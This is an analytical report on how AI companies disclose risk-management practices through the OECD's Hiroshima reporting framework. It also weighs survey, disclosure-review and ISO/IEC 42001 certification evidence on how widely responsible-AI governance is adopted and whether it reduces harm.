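Companies publish their own accounts of how they manage risk, and the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire the OECD runs for the G7, collects many of them in one place. By contrast, most outside auditors still need a developer's invitation, and Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until 2028.

### How the questionnaire works

The first version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions under seven themes, which together cover the 11 actions in the G7's code.

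| Theme | Questions | One thing the organisation has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it tests whether a model is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects privacy |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | Whether it trains staff in its risk policies |
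| Content authentication and provenance | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI |
| Research and investment | 4 | What research it does on safety and security |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

Some questions have several parts. One on security has five, ranging from protecting model weights to detecting insider threats.

Organisations write their own answers, at any length, and the OECD publishes them in full. In rules from the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD required organisations to attest that their answers were true to the best of their knowledge. Its staff would check that the organisation was based in an eligible country, had answered every question and had supplied working links, but would not assess the substance of the answers. In a notice above the list of reports, the OECD now says that it does not "review, screen, verify,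 or redact" submissions before publication, and that taking part does not certify anything.

The pilot rules allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from its public list of participants for acting out of line with its report, for giving information it did not believe to be accurate, or for going more than a year without a new report. But if the OECD does not compare reports with conduct, somebody else has to find any discrepancy. Suppose the hospital with the triage assistant reported in July that a senior doctor compares ratings with outcomes every month. If nobody made the comparison in August, the statement would still be on the OECD's website.

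### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The new version keeps the seven themes, but also covers AI agents and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue. According to the OECD (2026), it is simpler to fill in, which should help small and medium-sized companies, and it distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role.

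The most useful change for readers is probably the format. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so a reader can count how many organisations claim a practice and then look at how each describes it. The counts need careful interpretation because ticking a box takes less effort than describing a procedure. Of two organisations that tick "tests before release", one may have had outside experts attack its system for a week, while the other may have spent an afternoon on basic checks.

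### Who has reported

Sources give different totals for the first round because reports kept arriving. The largest outside study of the round is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026); "HAIP" stands for Hiroshima AI Process. The study, by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, appeared in January and used the 24 reports available in late November 2025.

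| Number of reports | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 19 | The first batch, from spring 2025 |
| 20 | The OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 24 | The study by Bogen and colleagues |
| 25 | The whole first round, which ended with a report from the Indian company Infosys on 29 December 2025 |
| 31 | Version 2.0, from June to September 2026 |

The OECD published all 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more in November. Of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round, 16 reported again, so adding the two rounds together would count them twice: Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, Microsoft, MGOIT, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce and TELUS. Google's inclusion is inferred from an unnamed US entry, which in the first round was Google's.

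Nine developers had not submitted another report by the end of November: ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. By then, their earlier reports were all more than a year old.

Fifteen of the 31 organisations were new, and nine of those were French, including RATP, the Paris public transport operator. The first round had no French participants. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, so participation may have grown more because of French recruitment than because AI developers in general became more open.

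Meta, xAI and Mistral AI did not report in either round, although Meta and Mistral AI helped to develop the questionnaire. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not report either, but Chinese companies are probably not eligible. Of the 12 companies that METR lists as having safety frameworks, five reported under version 2.0 (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI). Amazon reported only in the first round, and the other six (G42, Magic, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI) have never reported. Companies that have not reported may still publish a lot elsewhere, as Meta and xAI do with their safety frameworks.

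When version 2.0 came out, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it. Judging by the names on the OECD's published list of pledges, about 20 of them had reported, which is under 40%. Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Zalando were among those that had not. Ten of the 31 organisations that reported, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, were not on the list, so dividing 31 by 50 would overstate the share that kept their pledge.

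The pledges had no binding deadline. The OECD first encouraged organisations to report by 1 September 2026 to be included in its next analysis, but now says it will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

### What the OECD found

In its analysis of the first round, the OECD reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing and AI tools that help people understand a model's behaviour. It said larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society. This is plausible, but large firms also have more staff to write reports, and the OECD's analysis can't distinguish better risk management from better reporting.

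The clearest published figures for the second round concern AI agents. They come from *Governing agentic AI*, an OECD blog post of 1 December 2026 that gives its authors' views. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Some have a handful for internal research, while others have agent features in thousands of product releases, for uses such as customer service, legal research and health care.

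| What organisations report about agents | Number | Share of the 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| How they cover agents in risk management throughout the lifecycle | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessments of the whole system, not just the model | 8 | 31% |

An assessment of the whole system includes the tools and data an agent can reach, its memory, the other systems it connects to and the work it supports. For the hospital's agent that orders blood tests, testing the model alone might show that it almost always understands a nurse's request. But an assessor would have to examine the agent's permissions and the laboratory system to find that the agent can open any patient's record and that the laboratory accepts its orders without checking with anyone.

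Small organisations can do this too. One of the eight has fewer than ten employees, and it assesses what each AI tool can connect to and what the tool could do without a person involved.

Twenty of the 26 organisations (77%) reported specific practices for identifying agent risks. Nobody checked these reports, so some of the 20 may not have the practices they described. It is just as possible that some of the other six have such practices and left them out. The organisations also volunteered, and companies with nothing to report seem less likely to fill in the questionnaire, so 77% is not an estimate for companies that use agents in general.

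### What Anthropic and OpenAI answered

The two companies' first reports, both from 15 April 2025, show how differently organisations can treat the same questions.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to the company's own pages, mostly its Transparency Hub, in 36 of its 39 answers. These include the answers on outside expertise, technical standards and the sources of training data. The report answers all five parts of the security question with one reference to two sections of the hub. In one of the other three answers, Anthropic states that all its staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join.

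The linked pages may contain good answers, but Anthropic can change them at any time, so the report does not preserve what the company claimed in April 2025. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had done what it said would first need dated copies of the hub.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) puts much more in the answers themselves:

- On outside checks, OpenAI names METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes as testers. It adds that more than 100 outside experts, who between them spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release.
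- On standards, it lists eight bodies or groups of standards to which it contributes, including ISO's work on risk management. The question was whether an organisation contributes to standards "and/or" uses them, so OpenAI could answer it without saying which ones it follows. Elsewhere it describes its classification of risks as aligned with ISO 27001, the information-security standard, and with NIST.
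- On training data, its answer about intellectual property describes what it removes: duplicates, websites known for pirated content, and websites whose owners have opted out. That answer does not name the datasets that remain.

Each answer is useful, but none would replace the records an auditor needs. The tests by METR and Apollo were evaluations, not audits. A company that helps write an ISO standard does not necessarily meet it. A newspaper can't determine from a list of filters whether its articles are in the training data unless it can see what the filters removed and when.

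### Hard to compare and hard to verify

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who helped design the framework, as well as developers, deployers and civil-society groups. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group, so the survey is a poor guide to industry opinion. About half the respondents knew of the framework but did not know it in detail.

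The reports were hard to compare because they differed in scope and perspective. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and one focused on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and ten took a mixed or different approach.

Length is also a poor indicator of how much a report covers. In Bogen and colleagues' list of reports, Microsoft's is the longest at 60 pages, and Anthropic's has 10. TELUS Digital's is the second longest at 43 pages, although the company marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

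The problems with verification are more serious. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish existing practices from planned or trial ones. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates. If the hospital wrote "we monitor performance across patient groups", readers could not tell whether it had run the monthly comparison since February or its board hoped to start one next year.

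This was partly due to how the questionnaire was worded. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", to which "yes, we have a policy" is a fair answer. But Bogen and colleagues noticed that some foundation model developers gave less specific information than other companies, even though they had the staff to answer in detail and faced close public attention. These developers relied on documents they had already published and were vague about how their policies worked in practice. They may have been cautious about trade secrets or lawsuits, or may simply have wanted to avoid repeating what they had already written.

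The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted first-round reports, are donors to Brookings, and that one of its ten authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it appeared. There is little sign that these ties softened the findings, which are mostly unflattering to large developers.

### What companies gained from reporting

One of the main findings of Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025) is that writing a report may improve a company even if outsiders can't verify the report. In April and May 2025, they interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants: seven Japanese companies and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). Most of the interviewees had written their company's answers. They spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, usually for 30 to 45 minutes.

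Many developers found answering the questions useful internally, because staff had to talk to other departments, compare what each was doing and agree on who was responsible. This could help the hospital too. A question about how it handles incidents might bring together the emergency department, which knows about the patient with sepsis, and the software team, which may not know about the patient.

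Some companies mainly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to gather new data and prepare documents. Several Japanese companies had significant difficulty explaining the exercise to other departments and coordinating their answers.

The companies also wrote for different readers, including governments, business customers, the public and their own employees, which helps explain the uneven reports that Bogen and colleagues later found. A business customer may want test procedures, while a student looking for a job needs something short and readable. Interviewees were often unsure how much detail to give, but some thought the vague questions helped because a broad idea of "advanced AI" left room for newer systems such as agents.

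The evidence for internal benefits is encouraging but limited. All the interviewees worked for companies that had chosen to take part, and people who spent weeks on a report may be inclined to call it worthwhile. Neither study measured whether companies found more risks or had fewer incidents after reporting.

### Where the reports stand on the four levels of adoption

A practice that a developer describes in a public questionnaire counts as "announced." Some answers cite evidence that supports a higher level, so it makes more sense to classify each claim than each report. Four claims from the 2025 reports show the range of levels.

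| Claim | Evidence a reader can find | Level |
|---|---|---|
| All Anthropic staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join | Anthropic's statement | Announced |
| OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capabilities | The published Preparedness Framework | Written into procedures |
| More than 100 outside experts tested GPT-4o | OpenAI's own account in its report and system card | Announced, though the company describes work it has done |
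| METR and Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model | Results in the system card, and named testers who can confirm them | Independently checked, but only for the abilities they tested |

Without dated records of the tests, the GPT-4o claim does not reach the "in operation" level. It is the easiest claim to misjudge because it is specific, is written in the past tense, and may well be true.

### Disclosing audits without ranking companies

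Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports show which parts an independent auditor has checked, along with the auditor's name, the date and the findings. Readers could then give more weight to those parts. The OECD adopted some of their other ideas in version 2.0, such as mixing structured and open questions and distinguishing more clearly between developers and deployers, but it did not list audit disclosure among the main changes.

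At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented criteria for judging the reports, along with a sample ranking, and some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part, and that a fair evaluation would have to allow for differences between industries and cultures. They suggested keeping external audits separate from the reporting framework.

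The objection to ranking has some merit. A ranking based on the first-round reports would have rewarded good writing more than good risk management. Anthropic's ten pages of links would probably have scored badly. Bogen and colleagues describe small firms that used long lists of standards to look more mature than their size would suggest. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does rank companies, and a much smaller share of companies agreed to submit reports to it in 2025 than in 2024, although nobody has shown that the ranking caused the fall.

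The objection is much weaker against audit disclosure. A company could report an audit done entirely outside the OECD's process, which is compatible with Ema and colleagues' wish to keep the two separate. The OECD would not have to score anyone or check the audit itself. A company without an audit would write "none", which is information its customers can use. Some companies may dislike that because it could expose gaps, the reason Bogen and colleagues give for companies' reluctance about comparisons in general. A small company that can't afford an audit has a better complaint, and readers should not treat its "none" like that of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

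The OECD would need to ask for the scope of the audit and the criteria the auditor used, in addition to the details Bogen and colleagues propose. Otherwise, as with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a clean result might cover only the hospital's appointment reminders.

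## Adoption across other organisations

Only a tiny share of the organisations that use AI answer the OECD's questionnaire. Evidence about the rest has to come from reviews of company documents, surveys of managers and counts of certificates.

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations themselves, and a company's statement that it keeps a register of its AI models does not prove that it does. But such a statement is more specific than "we have an AI strategy" and easier to disprove, so it helps to sort companies' claims by the level of adoption they report.

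### What 2,972 companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) reviews the disclosures of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The team allotted more of the sample to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, then chose companies mainly by market value and number of employees.

A language model filled in a questionnaire for each company from its annual reports, governance pages, privacy policies and similar documents. It could record only answers that a document stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, but the description of the method includes no error rate. Companies could correct or add to their entries, but the report acknowledges only 14 for actively sharing their practices, so the figures mostly measure what companies publish.

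| Level the claim asserts | What the company says it has | Share of the 2,972 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Announced | A commitment to a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| Written into procedures | Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Written into procedures | A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| In operation | At least one type of AI impact assessment | 28% |
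| In operation | Controls against bias | 9% |
| In operation | A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |
| Independently checked | A third-party audit as a control against bias | About 0.2% |

The last figure is calculated from two published ones. Of the 9% of companies with controls against bias, 2% cited a third-party audit, which is 0.18% of all companies, or about five.

Board oversight is much more common than a policy on human oversight, perhaps because a board can add AI to a committee's duties in one meeting. Boards that are formally responsible for AI may still seldom discuss it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite a Deloitte survey, based on a different sample, in which only 14% of boards regularly discussed AI.

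The figure for registers, 2.7%, is the most worrying for an auditor, who can't tell which systems were never assessed without a list of them all. But it probably underestimates how many companies keep such a list. The invented hospital company has a register of 40 systems but no particular reason to mention it in its annual report, so the language model would not have recorded it.

Companies disclose just as little about hiring software. Of those reviewed, 447 (15%) said they used AI in human resources, and only 7.4% of those, or about 33, said they consulted staff responsible for diversity and inclusion on AI projects. A company with software like the CV-ranking tool would want someone to ask how it treats older or disabled applicants, but that person could also be a statistician or lawyer, so the figure doesn't show that the other 414 ignored the problem.

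### What managers say in surveys

Surveys can cover practices that companies don't publish, but the answers depend on what respondents know and how generously they judge their employers. The responsible AI chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, uses a survey run with the consultancy McKinsey. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), about 500 organisations responded between December 2025 and January 2026, none of them in China. McKinsey has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises companies on AI.

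The best-known result is that the share of organisations without responsible-AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in a year. This figure comes from a question about what effect an organisation's policies had had, not whether it had any. "Have not implemented RAI policies" was one of the possible answers, and the other 89% chose a different one, which could be "no significant impact". This is reasonable evidence that most of these organisations think they have a policy, but an auditor can't tell from it what the policy requires or which systems it covers.

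More organisations have also made a business function mainly responsible for AI governance. Stanford HAI reports that the share without one fell from 9% to 5%. Information security was the most common choice, at 21%, ahead of risk and compliance at 19% and dedicated AI governance roles at 17%.

The same survey suggests that many policies have yet to become routine work. It measured maturity on a four-point scale:

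1. The organisation has developed basic practices.
2. It is integrating them.
3. All the necessary practices are in place.
4. Comprehensive practices are fully operational.

The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. Asia-Pacific, excluding China, scored highest at 2.5, and North America and Latin America scored 2.2. So most organisations say they have policies, but on average they don't claim to have all the necessary practices in place.

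Among respondents, 74% considered inaccurate outputs a relevant risk and 71% said they were actively reducing it. For actions that an AI system takes on its own or that nobody intended, the figures were 44% and 29%. "Actively reducing" could refer to daily tests or just a warning on the login page, but the gap suggests that controls for AI agents lag behind controls for wrong answers.

Respondents can more easily overstate their progress in other surveys. In a US survey by PwC (2025), 61% of 310 business leaders placed their organisations in the two most advanced stages, where responsible AI is "actively integrated into core operations and decision-making". PwC sells advice on reaching those stages. According to DIGIT, OutSystems, which sells a platform for developing AI applications, found that 96% of the organisations it surveyed used AI agents but only a small fraction had centralised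 their governance. The finding may be correct, but OutSystems has a commercial interest in solving the problem it describes.

Adoption is harder to track among small firms and public bodies. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, a sample the OECD describes as non-representative. It found that use of off-the-shelf AI continued to grow, but firms still varied in how securely and strategically they integrated it into their business.

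CADE's *OECD publishes new report on governing with artificial intelligence in government* summarises the OECD's findings that many governments have AI strategies but often lack concrete guidance for carrying them out. Their mechanisms for monitoring and evaluating AI are also weak, which limits their ability to detect risks. Companies show a similar pattern, with many announcements and less evidence of practice. However, the summary does not give a share of agencies to compare with the company figures.

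### How many certificates exist

Nobody keeps an official total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although they should be easier to count than policies because each one has an issuer, a scope and an expiry date. The usual source for such figures is the ISO Survey, ISO's annual count of management-system certificates. Its 2024 edition covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, so it has no breakdown of these certificates by country or sector.

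The only available worldwide figure, around 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, is weak. It comes from NovelVista, a training company, which cites unnamed "industry compilations". These could easily miss some organisations, because certifiers confirm individual certificates on request but there is no central list.

For comparison, the ISO survey (2025) counted 96,709 information security certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, covering 179,877 sites. That is about 276 information security certificates for every AI certificate in the compilations. Even if the compilations had missed nine out of ten AI certificates, there would be 3,500 of them, and the ratio would be about 28 to one.

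ISO's totals are also hard to compare from year to year. Its survey shows 1,474,118 certificates for quality management under ISO 9001 in 2024, up from 837,978 in 2023. A 76% rise in one year is hard to believe for a standard that companies have used for decades, so most of the difference probably comes from changes in which certifiers' data reached the survey.

The market for AI certificates is still at an early stage, as in Japan. ISMS-AC (2026), a Japanese body that accredits certifiers, began accepting applications for AI management systems in July 2025 and accredited the first two certifiers on 14 January 2026. Its information-security scheme also started small, growing from 144 certified organisations at the end of the first year on record to 852 at the end of the third, and has since reached 8,470. A few hundred AI certificates less than three years after the standard's publication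 therefore don't show that companies have rejected it.

Many more organisations use ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. In the McKinsey survey that Stanford HAI used, 36% of organisations said the standard influenced their decisions on responsible AI, which would be about 180 of the 500. It is very unlikely that all of these are certified, because they would then make up about half the world's certificate holders. Most presumably use the standard as guidance, which may improve their work but gives outsiders nothing to rely on.

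Counts of independent checks other than certificates are also small. In New York City, for example, researchers found bias audits from 18 employers.

### Why the figures disagree

A reader could cite these sources to claim that nearly all organisations have adopted responsible AI or that hardly any have.

| Source | Who provided the information | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
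| Stanford HAI | About 500 organisations outside China | Any answer other than "have not implemented" policies | 89% |
| PwC | 310 US business leaders | Placing one's own organisation in the top two stages | 61% |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO | Public documents of 2,972 companies | Naming a governance framework | 13% |
| NovelVista | Unnamed compilations | Holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | About 350 organisations |

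Much of the disagreement arises because the sources count different things. The hospital company would count towards the first figure as soon as its board approved an AI policy, but towards the last only after an outside audit.

Adoption figures also depend on which organisations are surveyed. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO cite McKinsey's finding that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business in 2025, while the OECD's figure for firms that year was 20.2%. Consultancies' surveys tend to reach large companies. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 36% of the 1,719 people who answered McKinsey's 2026 survey on the state of AI worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Very few firms are that big, so unweighted results from such a sample represent large companies much better than the economy as a whole.

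Reported adoption of AI agents also depends on whether a survey asks about using them or scaling them. Only 12% of McKinsey's respondents said they were scaling agents in their IT departments, where agents were most common, while OutSystems found that 96% used agents "in some capacity". One engineer trying out an agent would count towards the OutSystems figure but not McKinsey's.

In the review of company documents, only 13% of companies named any framework. Of those, 53% cited the EU's AI Act, or about 7% of all the companies.

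Errors also arise when other sources repeat the figures. The review found that 72% of companies "do not report" any AI impact assessment, but a Thomson Reuters article said that 72% "conduct no" assessments. The UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice*, a short launch notice, rounds the 13% that named a framework down to one in ten. The review itself says that 28.7% of companies adhere to a framework, then adds that nearly nine in ten do not, which fits only the 13% figure. It later uses 28.7% for something else, so the first use may be a mistake.

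Stanford HAI make a similar slip in the chapter's highlights, which say that AI governance roles "grew 17%" in 2025. The underlying chart shows that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility rose from 14% to 17%.

### One headline figure under a stricter definition

In the review, 28% of companies (836) report at least one impact assessment of any type. Data protection assessments are the most common, reported by 18% of all companies. Only 7% report a human rights assessment, and 5% an ethical one.

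An assessment finds possible harms, but somebody also needs the authority to step in when they occur. For the triage assistant, the hospital's test on 5,000 past patients would have been of little use if nobody could have switched the assistant off. A stricter definition therefore requires a company to report both an impact assessment and a policy on human oversight. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 28.7% of the 836 companies reported both:

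> 0.287 × 836 ≈ 240 companies
>
> 240 ÷ 2,972 ≈ 8.1%

The share falls from 28% to 8%. Some of the other 596 companies may have an oversight policy that they don't publish. If all 596 did, the share would return to 28%, and companies that publish nothing about either practice could raise it further. But none of the 240 companies had to prove that it had carried out its assessment or followed its policy.

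In the same data, 28.7% of companies that report an assessment also report an oversight policy, compared with 6% (roughly 129) of the 2,136 companies that report no assessment. About 369 companies report an oversight policy in total. The link may exist because well-organised companies do both, or because companies that disclose more about themselves are more likely to mention both.

### What goes with adoption

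Company size is the clearest predictor of adoption. In the review, 60% of companies worth $50 billion or more reported an AI strategy, against 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. The shares reporting independent resources on AI ethics were 16.4% and 6%. Larger organisations also expected to spend more on putting responsible AI into practice. In the survey used by Stanford HAI, 41% of those with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more, while most of those with less than $1 billion expected to spend under $5 million.

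Other differences between the companies may explain part of the effect of size. Large companies publish longer reports, which gives the language model more to find. Location could matter too, since 45% of the largest companies were headquartered in North America and half of the smallest were in Asia. The published comparison does not separate size from region.

Adoption also varies widely between industries. In communication services, 34.4% of companies named a governance framework, followed by information technology at 26.6% and finance at 24.1%. In energy, only 2.9% did. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO suggest that the leading sectors use AI more heavily and face pressure to formalise their controls earlier. This is plausible, so the low figure for energy could partly reflect lower use of AI. But a quarter of energy companies reported an AI strategy, so low use can't explain all of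 it.

Regulation seems to encourage adoption, although the evidence is indirect. Companies named the EU's AI Act more often than any other framework, and nearly half of those that named it operated outside the EU. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow a framework if the law requires it. However, naming a law is weak evidence of following it, especially as the Act's main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

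The GDPR already gives people in the EU rights over their personal data. In the review, 25% of European and British companies let users have their data deleted and stop AI systems from processing it, compared with 16% of all companies. In the survey used by Stanford HAI, 60% of organisations said the GDPR influenced their responsible-AI decisions, compared with 43% for the AI Act, 33% for the NIST framework and 16% for the OECD AI Principles. The OECD figure had been 21% a year earlier. Organisations may be moving to more detailed texts, some of which build on the OECD's principles.

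Customer demand probably helps explain why organisations adopt standards. A 2025 survey by IFAN, a federation of standards users, drew 861 responses, mostly from small and European organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* reports that quality and safety were the main reasons for adopting standards, while regulation and suppliers' requirements were reasons for using them day to day. The survey covered standards of every kind, so it can't show how many companies want an AI certificate because a buyer asked for one.

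### What holds it back

In the survey used by Stanford HAI, organisations most often named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle to responsible AI (59%, up from 51% a year earlier), followed by limited resources (48%), regulatory uncertainty (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Only 14% named a lack of support from executives, though respondents may be reluctant to blame their own bosses. The ranking fits the growth in policies, because a board can approve a policy quickly, while a hospital would need months to train nurses to recognise an AI rating they should overrule.

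More companies may report an obstacle because more of them have begun the work that reveals it. A company that has never tried to test its systems for bias, for example, may not know that its staff lack the skills to do so.

The figure for regulatory uncertainty is consistent with the evidence that regulation encourages adoption. Clear rules give companies a reason to act, but companies have a reason to wait when a rule's start date is changing and its standards are unfinished. The EU has given companies both clear and unsettled rules within a few years.

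The OECD found that lack of time, maintenance costs and skills gaps hindered small firms' use of digital tools in general. A firm that struggles to maintain its software is unlikely to keep a model register. According to CADE, governments are also short of skills and money, have old computer systems and struggle to share data.

### Whether adoption reduces harm

None of these surveys or reviews isolates the effect of a risk-management framework on incidents or harm. The closest evidence is the opinion of organisations that adopted one. In the survey used by Stanford HAI, 25% said their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier.

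Some of that rise occurred because more organisations had policies. If only organisations with policies could report an effect, the share of them reporting one rose from 17 out of 76 (22%) to 25 out of 89 (28%), an increase of 6 percentage points instead of 8.

The answers are also hard to reconcile with another result from the same survey. Only 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident, the same share as the year before. So about three times as many organisations credited their policies with reducing incidents as reported having any. Some may have been thinking of small mishaps they would not call incidents, or of incidents they believe would otherwise have happened. Nobody can check that belief without knowing what would have happened without the policy.

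Among organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. These changes do not show that policies fail. Because 8% of about 500 respondents is only about 40 organisations, a few different answers would change the percentages noticeably. Better monitoring can also raise the number of incidents recorded, as the hospital's monthly comparison did.

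Public incident records don't settle the question either. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Over the same period, more organisations adopted policies, but they also used more AI, and journalists may have paid more attention to it.

Commercial studies often measure business success instead of harm. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and compliance products, found that organisations with visible AI strategies were twice as likely to see revenue growth from AI as those with informal approaches, a result cited by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO. The strategies may not have caused the growth, because well-run companies may be better at both writing strategies and making money.

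A convincing study would need a comparison group and many more organisations. Suppose that 8% of organisations without a framework have an incident in a year, and that a framework cuts this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,550 organisations in each group, or roughly ten times as many as answered McKinsey's survey.

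Errors inside one organisation would be easier to study because they are much more common than reported incidents. The hospital company could introduce its monthly comparison at one hospital six months before the other, have doctors at both review the same number of randomly chosen ratings, and compare how often the assistant rated patients too low. With only two hospitals, other differences between them could still explain the result, but a chain of 40 could choose at random which hospitals started first.
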